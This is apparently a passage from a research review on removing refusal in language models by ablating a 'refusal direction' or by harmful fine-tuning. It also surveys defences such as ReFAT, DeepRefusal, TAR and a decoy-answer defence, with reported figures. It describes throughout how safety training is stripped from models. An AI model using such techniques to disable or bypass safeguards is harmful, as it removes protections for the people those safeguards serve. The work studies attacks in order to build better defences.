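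The generalisation has limits, because models don't automatically have a clean direction for an abstract concept. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) compared models of different sizes on descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant situations. They chose emotion because some of the smaller models have no safety-trained version. By the last layer, the two kinds of description clustered separately only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions in their activations. Linear classifiers trained on the activations also did clearly better in models with more than about 2,000. Many current models are at least that wide, so this is a modest qualification.

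Their discussion of theory also implies that the existence of a direction separating a set of harmful instructions from a set of harmless ones is no evidence by itself. In a space of D dimensions, a flat boundary can separate D + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled. In a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions, some direction will therefore split 256 instructions perfectly into any two groups, even groups chosen by tossing a coin. Arditi and colleagues' result is evidence only because the direction they found changed the models' behaviour on new instructions.

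Another reason to expect ablation to succeed is that refusal is close to a yes-or-no decision, and a model may condense everything relevant to such a decision into one number before it responds. Suppose it refuses whenever wᵀx is greater than some positive threshold c, where x is the activation and w is a fixed direction. Computing wᵀx might take dozens of layers and draw on knowledge of chemistry, law and what people usually want when they phrase a request a certain way, or it might take only a crude check for alarming words. In both cases, removing the w component from x sets wᵀx to zero, so the model never refuses. Successful ablation at such a bottleneck therefore doesn't show how much computation went into the decision.

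To judge a statement such as "The city of New York is in the United States", a model has to retrieve a fact and then answer TRUE or FALSE. Du and colleagues computed a truth direction in the same way as the refusal directions, and added or subtracted it to flip the answers. For statements about cities, the effect in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.88 of the largest change possible. This shows that a narrow part of the activations controls the answer, but not that the model's knowledge of geography is shallow.

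Small edits can also bring out complicated skills, as the rank-one and rank-two LoRA additions to GPT-3 did. A natural explanation is that pretraining had supplied nearly everything the new tasks needed and the additions only made the model use it. We therefore can't infer much about how complicated refusal is from the fact that a rank-one change to each matrix removes it.

These arguments are good, but the bottleneck argument assumes that the decision takes only one route. A model could have several. One might respond to the request, another to the model's own answer turning harmful, and a third to a standing instruction. Deleting one direction might leave the other routes working. Some people would say that a model with only one route has shallow safety training by definition, however complex the computation before the bottleneck. They would expect ablation to rarely succeed on deep training,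 and would consider even 0.60 too high. So part of the disagreement over the invented figures is a sixth disagreement about what "depth" means. Whether refusal in real models uses one direction or several is a separate empirical question.

The truth experiment is also weaker support than it first appears, because Du and colleagues changed the verdict by adding a vector, which does not test whether the verdict needs that direction. A model with three independent mechanisms for refusal could be made to refuse by activating any one of them, and would still refuse if one were removed.

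### Where ablation worked badly

Du and colleagues found a model that behaves like this, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned only on example answers. It refused 99% of harmful prompts. Adding its refusal direction made it refuse every harmless prompt, but it still refused 79% of the harmful ones after that direction was ablated. Apparently its refusal did not depend on that direction. They may have missed a better one, since they used the same general method for every version. But the method worked almost perfectly on the finished chat model, which has the same architecture and base. Training on examples can't be the whole explanation, because six of the 13 models from 2024 had learned to refuse that way and ablation worked on them.

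The figures for Llama 2 are similarly uneven. Arditi and colleagues tested the ablated models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with and without the developer's default system prompt. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with.

| Ablated model | With its default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
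| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt, unlike Qwen's, contains explicit safety rules, so the team first thought the wording explained the difference. But when they gave two of the ablated Qwen models the Llama 2 prompt, compliance hardly fell, to 75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B. They then tried 12 varied system prompts on both 7B models. Llama 2 complied with 30.0% of requests on average and Qwen with 76.7%, with standard deviations across prompts of 23.3 and 5.9 points respectively. The difference seems to come from how the models respond to system prompts in general.

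This shows that the success of ablation was not guaranteed, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about depth. Llama 2 7B has the same weights and training with or without a system prompt. If success means complying with most requests, ablation succeeds on that model in one condition and fails in the other, so something besides the depth of its training must affect the outcome. The comparison with Qwen is more useful because the models differ while the prompts stay the same.

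Young made the broadest comparison of this kind. He applied several removal methods, under the same limits, to an earlier and a later release from each of four model families and to a pair of smaller Qwen models. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts. After direction-based removal, the later release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the earlier one's to 37 points above it. The largest increase came in the OLMo family. The unmodified OLMo releases refused 83% and 84% of prompts, but one of the methods left the earlier release refusing 4% and the later one 65%. Models that refuse equally often when unmodified can therefore respond very differently to the same kind of edit.

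Much of the remaining variation is hard to interpret. When Young repeated the process on the smaller pair with a different random seed, the share of refusals changed by a median of 9 points and in one case by 25. Only the OLMo increase was clearly larger than this noise by both of his estimates. In the Gemma family, the increase came entirely from one set of prompts about malicious code, and on the public prompt sets the later release kept less refusal than the earlier one. The results also depended on the type of removal method and the limit on how far an edit could change the model. Young calls his figures upper bounds on the refusal that remains, because people had already shared versions of some of the same models that refused far less.

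Some models may also have resisted for a mechanical reason. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the weight edit deletes only part of the direction. When Young corrected for this in one of the methods, refusal fell in all four of these models, but the gap between the two OLMo releases only shrank from 61 points to 57. He could not explain the remaining gap. The releases differ in their later training and in details of architecture, and he did not measure how many directions refusal uses or any other form of depth.

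Someone who favours 0.60 over 0.88 can cite all these cases to show that ablation often works badly on models nobody designed to resist it (developers have since tried to train resistant models deliberately). But a likelihood ratio compares two probabilities, and frequent failures could lower both. If system prompts and rescaled outputs cause ablation to fail on shallow and deep models alike, the right pair might be about 0.60 and 0.59, and a success would again mean almost nothing. To show that success is informative, researchers would need to find that ablation fails more often on models that are deeper by some independent measure.

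For most of the five senses of depth, nobody has ranked models by depth and then compared how well ablation worked on them. The studies of opening tokens and of safety-critical weights did not do this, and if depth means how hard refusal is to remove, the ranking and the result are the same thing. Reasoning is a partial exception. Yamaguchi and colleagues showed in a separate experiment that the chain of thought influences refusal in their four models, and ablation was less reliable on those models than on models that answer immediately. The sample is small, and the models differ from the 2024 ones in many other ways. Still, if depth means dependence on reasoning, the result is a reason to think ablation is less likely to succeed on a deep model than on a shallow one, and to treat a clean ablation of a reasoning model as more informative than any of the 13 successes in 2024.

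## What ablation shows that fine-tuning does not

Successfully removing refusal reveals little about how deep safety training goes. But ablation and fine-tuning remove it in different ways, and researchers can learn from how a method works as well as whether it works. The 2024 ablation result could have taught them three new things: that refusal depends on a quantity that ablation can locate inside the model, that the model could already produce harmful answers before anyone edited it, and how to distinguish recognising harm from refusing. Fine-tuning results weaken all three claims, though not equally.

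### Necessity and sufficiency

When fine-tuning removes refusal, researchers learn that a model with slightly different weights complies. But training changes many weights at once, so the outcome doesn't show which changes mattered.

Ablation changes a single quantity that researchers choose beforehand, z = r̂ᵀx, which is the component of the residual stream along the refusal direction. The removal test sets z to zero to check whether z is necessary for refusal, and the addition test raises z to check whether a high z is sufficient. Arditi and colleagues claim both for all 13 models.

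Ablation and addition each help check the other's results. Ablation could stop a model refusing simply by damaging it, but damage is unlikely to make a model politely decline to list the health benefits of yoga, as Gemma 7B did when the team added the direction. Addition can also mislead. In Du and colleagues' results for the example-trained Llama 3.1 8B, addition worked but ablation mostly failed.

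"Necessary" and "sufficient" are weaker here than in logic because they apply only to the requests the team tested and the amount of r it added. The tests also do not establish what z measures. With r added, Gemma declined to discuss yoga, writing that it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The addition may have made the model treat yoga as a danger, or it may only have made the model begin a refusal, which it then completed with a plausible reason.

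Even so, fine-tuning has no counterpart to this pair of tests. Someone who knows only that a fine-tuned model complies can't predict the effect of raising or lowering any particular quantity inside the original model.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger et al. (2025) disputed that refusal depends on a single direction. They searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by comparing averages, and reported finding several independent directions, and cones of directions, that control refusal. A cone is the set of all combinations a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … of a few directions v₁, v₂, … with no negative coefficients.

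Ablating a single direction can stop a model from refusing even if other refusal directions remain, depending on how the model combines them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a request has components x₁ and x₂ along two perpendicular directions, and the model refuses when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 5. A harmful request at (3, 3) totals 6, but setting either component to zero leaves 3, so the model complies. Adding 6 to either component of a harmless request at (0, 0) makes the model refuse. Both directions therefore pass the ablation and addition tests, and so does every direction in the cone between them.

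Now suppose the model refuses when either x₁ or x₂ is greater than 2. Deleting one direction leaves the other at 3, so the model still refuses.

Ablation worked on the 13 models, which is evidence against the either-or arrangement, at least for plain requests, but is compatible with the sum. A direction that passes both tests therefore controls refusal but may not be the only one that does. In the sum example, a researcher who found x₁ first could easily mistake it for the whole decision.

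Wollschläger et al. conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, partly because intervening on one of the directions they found does not affect the others. This evidence is inconclusive, since x₁ and x₂ don't affect each other either and still feed into a single decision. To show that there are separate mechanisms, researchers would need to find models that keep refusing until several directions are removed together. The example-trained Llama 3.1 8B is a candidate, and so are the Llama 2 models that mostly kept refusing under their default system prompt.

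Qwen2 7B seems to use much the same refusal direction for different kinds of harmful request, which favours the claim that ablation found something general. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, computed a separate refusal direction for each of several categories of harmful request. In Qwen2 7B, the direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the others.

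### Side effects of the edit

If z encoded only refusal, deleting it would leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Arditi and colleagues checked this with four standard tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

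| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, seven scores rose and eight fell, and the average change was almost zero. TruthfulQA fell in all five models, by 2.1 points on average. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, and answering them well often means declining to go along with the question, so a model that has stopped refusing might well do worse. Yang et al. (2023) saw a similar drop after fine-tuning away a model's safeguards. The drop therefore probably comes from the loss of refusal, whichever method removes it, and gives neither method an advantage.

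These tests measure ability, but a model can keep its abilities while its inclinations change. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes with a task unrelated to refusal. He gave the original and ablated versions of two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, the same analysts' briefs and debate transcripts on 60 companies listed in Warsaw. For each of 18 weeks, each version had to bet on whether each share would rise or fall. Five runs per bet produced 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in all, with no refusals.

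The ablated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% CI 8.5 to 16.0), and the ablated Qwen 7.4 points more often (95% CI 5.0 to 9.7). Neither edited model predicted prices better than its original. Both used fewer words of doubt when asked to argue against their own decision. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

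Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data, which makes that result the most credible of the three. He settled on the list of doubt words only afterwards. He also discarded his first run of the ablated Gemma because the edited model came with an outdated template that garbled the prompt, and he reran it with the right one. That is reassuring about his own figures, but other comparisons between original models and downloaded edited ones may have the same problem.

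The cause of the change is harder to establish. Both edited models came from the same publisher, whose exact procedure isn't public, and the study covers one task in one language. It also doesn't include a copy with an unrelated direction deleted or a fine-tuned copy. Deleting any direction from every layer might shift bets on shares, and then we would learn little from the result about the refusal direction in particular. Fine-tuning might shift them more. The refusal direction may carry a general caution that the model also uses when it refuses. This would fit the extra optimism and the missing words of doubt, but not Gemma's slightly lower confidence.

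If the result holds up, it narrows the claim about location. Refusal would still depend on z, but z would not be used only for refusal. Informal checks by Arditi and colleagues suggested that ablation does not change a model's chat personality, but such checks could easily miss a preference that only shows up over thousands of bets.

### Whether the ability was already there

Ablation uses no harmful answers and extracts only one vector from its instructions. For a stream of 2,880 dimensions, at two bytes per number, that vector takes up 5,760 bytes, or about two pages of text. The vector only determines what to delete, so when an ablated model gives a detailed harmful answer, the details must come from what the model learned before the edit.

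Fine-tuning on harmful answers gives less clear evidence than ablation of what a released model can do, because the fine-tuned model may be drawing on those answers. In the comparison on Llama 3 8B, the fine-tuned copy had been trained on 243 of them.

This difference is real but small, because several kinds of fine-tuning also supply little or no harmful content. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on ten examples each, one on harmful requests with compliant answers and the other on examples that gave the model a new identity. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to a varied set of requests from 1 to 5, and the average rose from close to 1 to about 4.5 for both copies. Ten examples can hardly have taught a model how to answer requests in many categories of harm.

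Qi et al. (2023) showed that training on innocent material can weaken refusal too. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models that other developers had adapted for medicine, law or finance. A version of Gemma 2 9B adapted for finance complied with 21% of plain harmful requests and 72% of harmful requests about finance. If the training data were as benign as they appear, the 21% can't reflect harmful answers in them, but the 72% might partly reflect financial knowledge the model acquired in training. The three adapted Llama 2 models still refused all the plain requests. Benign fine-tuning therefore supports the claim about stored ability in some models, whereas ablation supports it in nearly every model on which it works.

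Zhao and colleagues needed compliant answers for a fine-tuning experiment, so they subtracted the model's refusal direction and had it write the answers itself. Training on those answers could not have added outside knowledge, but the intervention on the activations had already shown that the model could write them.

Pretraining text contains plenty of harmful material, so most researchers would have expected these models to be able to produce such material before fine-tuning. A few hundred examples probably didn't teach them everything they wrote afterwards. Ablation gives cleaner evidence than fine-tuning that the models already had this ability.

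It is also unclear how much ability the answers demonstrate, since an answer can be harmful without being skilful. The main text of the 2024 paper prints part of one answer from an ablated Llama 3 8B, a mock exposé of an unnamed American president's heroin habit. Writing it took no specialist knowledge. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, found that making small models more willing to comply did little by itself to improve their work on legitimate security tasks.

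A poor answer from an ablated model is also weak evidence that the original model lacks the ability. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation made the reasoning models they tested worse at harmless tasks, so it may sometimes hide a skill that the original model has. To find out how well a model can answer questions about a dangerous subject, someone still has to check its answers for accuracy.

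### Recognising harm without refusing

The yoga example did not show whether the refusal direction represents harm or only refusal. Zou et al. (2023) and Zheng et al. (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests and argued that models represent harm and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Ordinary requests can't distinguish the two, because a well-trained model refuses the harmful ones and accepts the harmless ones. The team therefore collected exceptions: harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. Llama 3, for example, would not explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". At each layer, the team calculated

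s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂),

where h is the model's activation on one of these exceptions, μ₁ is the average activation on harmful requests it refused, and μ₂ is the average on harmless requests it accepted. A positive s means that the exception looks more like a refused harmful request than like an accepted harmless one.

They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template that surrounds it, just before the model begins its answer. At the end of the request, the exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests resembled other harmful requests even when the model accepted them. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the question about leaving a job resembled the refused harmful requests.

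The team computed a harmfulness direction from the difference between average activations at the end of the request, and a refusal direction from the difference at the end of the template. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, at the best layer for each, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction did so 100% of the time. Counting refusals therefore could not show that the two directions do different things.

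The team therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also the kind of word that opens a refusal. Adding a direction that represents harm should change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that represents refusal should leave it as "No".

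Adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction generally did not. An unchanged answer is weak evidence by itself, because an intervention that had no effect would look the same. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests was more informative, because it tended to make the model answer "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made the model surer that the request was harmless, and the answer should have stayed "No". The result makes sense if the direction controls whether the model gives a negative answer.

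The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to the whole input. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when added to the request alone. They also had to word the question differently for different models. They present the work as an existence proof and warn that larger models may differ.

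"Recognising harm" is also too broad a description, because the score s seems to reflect several kinds of harm that resemble the examples behind it, not one general concept. The harmfulness directions for different categories were less alike than the refusal directions. For hateful and violent requests in Qwen2, the average similarity with other categories was 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.89 for refusal. As a detector on a separate set of user conversations, the score averaged over layers caught 34% of the unsafe ones with Qwen2 and 32% with Llama 3, while a classifier built for the purpose caught 47%.

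This work helps interpret what ablation deletes. Arditi and colleagues also took their directions from the template tokens, so z probably reflects the decision to refuse more than the judgement that a request is harmful. But Zhao and colleagues reached their result by comparing averages and then adding and subtracting directions, so it does not depend on ablation.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

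Huang and colleagues had measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations, but not in which direction. Leong and colleagues measured the direction in their two fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B. They took the difference between the original model's average last-token activations on harmful and harmless requests, and checked whether that direction still separated the two kinds of request in the fine-tuned copies.

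In the copy trained on harmful answers, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests well in the middle layers but much less well in the upper ones. In the copy given a new identity, it separated them about as well as in the original at every layer. That copy's activations had also moved, but apparently at right angles to the direction. It complied because its upper layers raised the probability of openings such as "Here" and "Sure" enough to outweigh the signal to refuse. Fine-tuning can therefore produce compliance whether or not it suppresses the direction.

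Leong and colleagues describe the weaker signal in the first copy as damage to the recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest another reading, because the signal they found at the last token was mainly refusal. When they fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful examples, it began to accept harmful requests it had not seen in training, but the harmfulness score at the end of those requests hardly changed. The copy trained on harmful answers may therefore have kept its recognition of harm and lost only the later signal to refuse.

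Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found the same pattern in three more recent models that can write code. After harmful fine-tuning, the models complied with 97% to 98% of a set of harmful requests. The team then trained probes, simple linear classifiers, to distinguish harmful from benign requests using only the activations. In the late layers, a probe ranked a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen benign one more than 97% of the time. The figures were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning.

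Both teams examined the last token of the prompt, but Leong and colleagues reused a direction from the original model, while Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version. This difference may explain why Leong and colleagues saw a weaker signal. A fine-tuned model may still hold the information along a different direction, where a new probe would find it and the old direction would not. Tian and colleagues therefore say that their result does not prove that the original safety mechanism is unchanged. Some of the probes' accuracy might also come from differences in vocabulary between harmful and benign requests, which fine-tuning would probably not erase.

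An appendix by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the refusal direction survives harmful fine-tuning. They recomputed the direction by comparing harmless requests with harmful ones that the model had learned to accept. Adding the new direction to harmless requests still caused refusals at a high rate, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. This is puzzling because the addition moves a harmless request towards the average for harmful requests, which the fine-tuned model accepts. The explanation may be that they measured the direction at a single token but added it at many, which gives a much stronger push than any real request does. The appendix doesn't make clear whether they added it inside the fine-tuned model or the original. If it was the fine-tuned one, training had left the later steps of refusal working and mainly stopped harmful requests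 from triggering them.

Chhabra and colleagues provide the best evidence that someone can set them off again, although they studied benign fine-tuning. They took the refusal direction r₁ from the original model and wrote it into the weights of the adapted one. In the simplest version, they replaced a matrix W by

W' = W + αr₁(r₁ᵀW).

Apart from scale, this is the term that ablation subtracts, with the sign reversed. It amplifies whatever the layer already writes along r₁. The full method restricts the change to the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests. In the Gemma model adapted for finance, compliance fell from 21% to zero on plain harmful requests and from 72% to 7% on harmful requests about finance. False refusals of harmless instructions rose by 1.3 percentage points, the largest increase among the five models.

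Adding a refusal direction makes even an untouched model refuse, so a successful repair doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused the problem by weakening that direction. But this repair multiplies the signal the layer already writes, so it would do nothing if fine-tuning had erased that signal completely. In the one pair of models that the team analysed closely, Llama 2 7B and a medical version, the signal along the direction had shrunk by about a quarter. Almost none of the loss came from changes to the weights of the layer they examined, because earlier layers were already passing on a weaker signal.

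Fine-tuning may or may not work through the direction that ablation deletes, depending on the training. Benign medical training weakened the signal, training on harmful answers weakened it in the upper layers of one model, and training on a new identity left it unchanged. Refusal scores near zero, like those in the comparison on Llama 3 8B, do not show these differences.

### Whether a probe could have replaced ablation

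A critic can accept all this and still say that ablation was unnecessary, since researchers could have fine-tuned a model and then read its activations. The critic is right about the finding that models still recognise harm after they stop refusing. Leong and colleagues and Tian and colleagues found this that way, using probes that are simpler than ablation.

Reading activations could not have shown what refusal depends on, because a probe finds information whether or not the model uses it. Someone who saw only the probe's accuracy would expect the fine-tuned models that Tian and colleagues examined to refuse, but those models complied almost every time. To find out what makes a model refuse, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

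Fine-tuning followed by addition could also have shown, without ablation, that the direction is sufficient, since Chhabra and colleagues' repair is an addition test on a fine-tuned model. Leong and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one. In the original Llama 2, this brought back the preference for "Sorry" over "Sure" and showed which layers and tokens hold the relevant information. But patching replaces the whole vector, all 4,096 numbers in that model, so it can't show whether refusal depends on one direction within the vector or on many. Testing that requires removing the direction and leaving the rest of the vector in place.

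## Models that resist one removal method but not the other

Ablation and fine-tuning can both stop a model from refusing while leaving different things intact inside it. Researchers can test whether both methods still measure the same underlying property by hardening a model against one and then trying the other. If both measured how deeply safety training has changed a model, a model hardened against either one would also resist the other.

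A model can resist both methods, neither, only ablation, or only fine-tuning. Both methods work on ordinary chat models such as Llama 3 8B, though some releases resist ablation more than others. The useful cases are therefore deliberately hardened models.

It is surprising for a model to resist fine-tuning but not ablation, because permanent ablation has the same form as a LoRA addition. Whenever ablation defeats a model, some LoRA addition would defeat it in exactly the same way. If the model still resists fine-tuning, training must be failing to find that addition with a reasonable amount of compute. Resisting ablation but not fine-tuning is not surprising, since LoRA can make many changes that ablation can't.

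### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is learning, so that it learns to withstand them. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, used ablation as the attack. Their method, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse harmful requests, but for a proportion p of them it deletes the refusal direction from the activations while the model processes the request. For a harmful request x and a refusal y, the loss is

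−p log P(y | x, direction deleted) − (1 − p) log P(y | x),

plus a term for helpful answers to harmless requests. The model can lower the first term only by making refusal depend on something other than the deleted direction. Training also moves the direction, so the team recomputed it every few steps.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a similar method, DeepRefusal. They computed one direction before training and kept it fixed, but deleted it at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Their preferred version selects each layer with a 50% chance, then each token within a selected layer with a 50% chance, so the deletion happens at about a quarter of all layer and token positions. They also trained the model to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer, which addresses the worry that safety training affects only the opening words.

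Both teams compared their method with ordinary refusal training on the same examples, which separates the effect of ablation during training from that of extra safety training. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request after ablation, according to automatic judges.

| Method and model | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Training under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
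| ReFAT, Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| ReFAT, Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| ReFAT, Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| DeepRefusal, Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The improvement is large, and extra refusal examples explain little of it except in Yu and colleagues' Gemma model. The table can't show which method is better, because the teams used different requests, judges and versions of ablation. Their figures differ by 39 points even for the original Llama 3 8B.

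Neither method did much damage to general knowledge, but DeepRefusal's Llama 3 model refused 28.5% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 20.0% for a version trained in the same way without ablation. When the team deleted the direction everywhere during training, that figure rose to 49.5%. Lowering the probability of deletion from 0.5 to 0.3 made the defence fail abruptly, with ablation producing harmful answers 73.5% of the time.

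In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and two Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) on long refusals that explain why the request is harmful. Ablation lowered refusal rates by at most 10% in these models and by 70–80% in the baseline models. One explanation, which Young also gives, is that long refusals spread the refusal signal across many tokens, so less of it depends on what happens just before the answer begins.

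### Training against later fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training, or TAR, prepares a model for fine-tuning much as ReFAT prepares it for ablation. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the method. At each training step, the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning on the current weights θ to get attacked weights θ'. The loss measures how strongly the model with weights θ' prefers harmful answers to refusals, and the developer adjusts θ to reduce that preference. Another loss term keeps the model's ordinary answers and activations close to what they were. The aim is to produce a model that fine-tuning can't easily make compliant.

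In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa et al. apply their method, TAR, both to refusal and to restricting knowledge useful for weapons. They compare it with earlier methods in both settings and call it the first to be robust under the evaluation they consider. That qualification matters because a simulated attack can represent only some of the ways people might fine-tune a model.

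SEAM, by Wang et al. (2025), is meant to make a model useless if fine-tuning removes its refusal. It trains the model so that the gradient for learning harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary ability. Each step towards harmful answers should then make the model worse at everything else. Refusal would no longer be removable in the sense that requires the model to stay useful.

Neither method directly trains the model to refuse without its refusal direction. Defences built against fine-tuning often fail against methods that need no training. Kuo and colleagues report that such methods raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96% (97% in their conference abstract, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*).

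Some protection against fine-tuning can carry over to ablation, though. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ablated models they had trained with Booster, another defence against harmful fine-tuning. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5 7B, standard ablation gave an average score of 0.80 without the defence and 0.43 with it. An automated search for the best edit gave 0.85 and 0.77, so much of the protection disappeared. The team did not check whether its Booster models resisted fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show how resistance to fine-tuning relates to resistance to ablation.

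### Safety built into pretraining

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and TAR all adjust a finished model. Developers can also build safety into pretraining, which might spread it more widely through the model. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model, that differed in their pretraining data. One version used only text that a classifier had rated safe. Others added harmful passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, tags marking harmful content, example refusals, or all of these.

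The team gave every version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation. Ordinary SmolLM2 and the version trained only on safe text both lost much of their refusal. The version trained on safe and rewritten text refused the most harmful prompts before ablation but complied with many of them afterwards. The version with every ingredient lost the least refusal. With only 50 harmful prompts, the standard error on a refusal rate can reach seven percentage points, so the difference between the best and worst versions is more reliable than the exact order.

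The way the team found its direction makes the result harder to interpret. By their description, they subtracted each group's average from its activations, pooled the two groups, and took the direction in which the pooled activations varied most. But subtracting the averages removes the difference between them, and Arditi and colleagues define the refusal direction as that difference. In the toy example, the averages (4, 5) and (1, 1) would both become (0, 0). The remaining variation is among requests of the same kind, and its main direction may have little to do with refusal. The edit did weaken refusal in several models, so the direction had some connection to it. Still, the most robust version may have kept refusing because the direction was poorly chosen. The team also found that a Qwen3 model lost no refusal, although other researchers have ablated Qwen3 models successfully.

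### What fills the four combinations

| After ablation | After fine-tuning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | Gives way | Ordinary chat models, including Llama 3 8B |
| Gives way | Resists | Defences against fine-tuning, in many tests, if their developers' claims about fine-tuning hold |
| Resists | Gives way | No direct test of ReFAT or DeepRefusal |
| Resists | Resists | A partial improvement from ART |

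In theory, the most likely combination is a model that resists ablation but not fine-tuning, but the developers of the ablation defences did not look for it. Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT against ablation and four kinds of hostile prompt. Xie and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from the scope of their work in a footnote. The main comparison by Abu Shairah and colleagues covers only ablation. Brugere and colleagues, who tested seven defences on eight models, also excluded harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat. ReFAT and DeepRefusal probably would not survive fine-tuning intact, since both were themselves created by brief fine-tuning, but this is a guess.

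Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) adds simulated ablation to the training of an existing defence against fine-tuning attacks. Kuo and colleagues, who proposed it, say that it lowers the success of both fine-tuning attacks and attacks that need no training, such as ablation, with a reduction of 10–20% for the second kind. Many attacks could still succeed after a reduction of that size, so this is weak evidence that a model can resist both.

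In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models under simulated ablation and then fine-tuned them, but his defence doesn't try to preserve refusal. The released model refuses as usual. If someone ablates it, it complies, but it has learned to give fluent answers that contain a critical error. Seven of the eight models he tried met his criteria. For those seven, an automatic judge rated between 51% and 90% of the ablated models' answers to hazardous requests as containing a flaw that would make the procedure fail.

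He then fine-tuned the ablated Qwen3-14B in several ways. The table shows the share of answers with a fatal flaw and the share of critical details the answers got right.

| Ablated Qwen3-14B | Fatal flaw | Critical details right |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20% | 53% |
| Defence | 83% | 16% |
| Defence, then further training on harmless material | 42% | 16% |
| Defence, then training on another model's hazardous answers | 30% | 38% |
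| Defence, then training on falsified versions of those answers | 87% | 15% |

Training on harmless material made the answers vaguer, which reduced the fatal flaws but didn't restore correct details. Training on informative answers restored many of them. After reinforcement learning, which here rewarded compliance without checking correctness, more than half of the answers still had fatal flaws. The defence therefore held against some kinds of further training and partly failed against another. This result fits none of the four combinations, because they are defined with fine-tuning as a single test.

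### Separate properties or defences fitted to their tests

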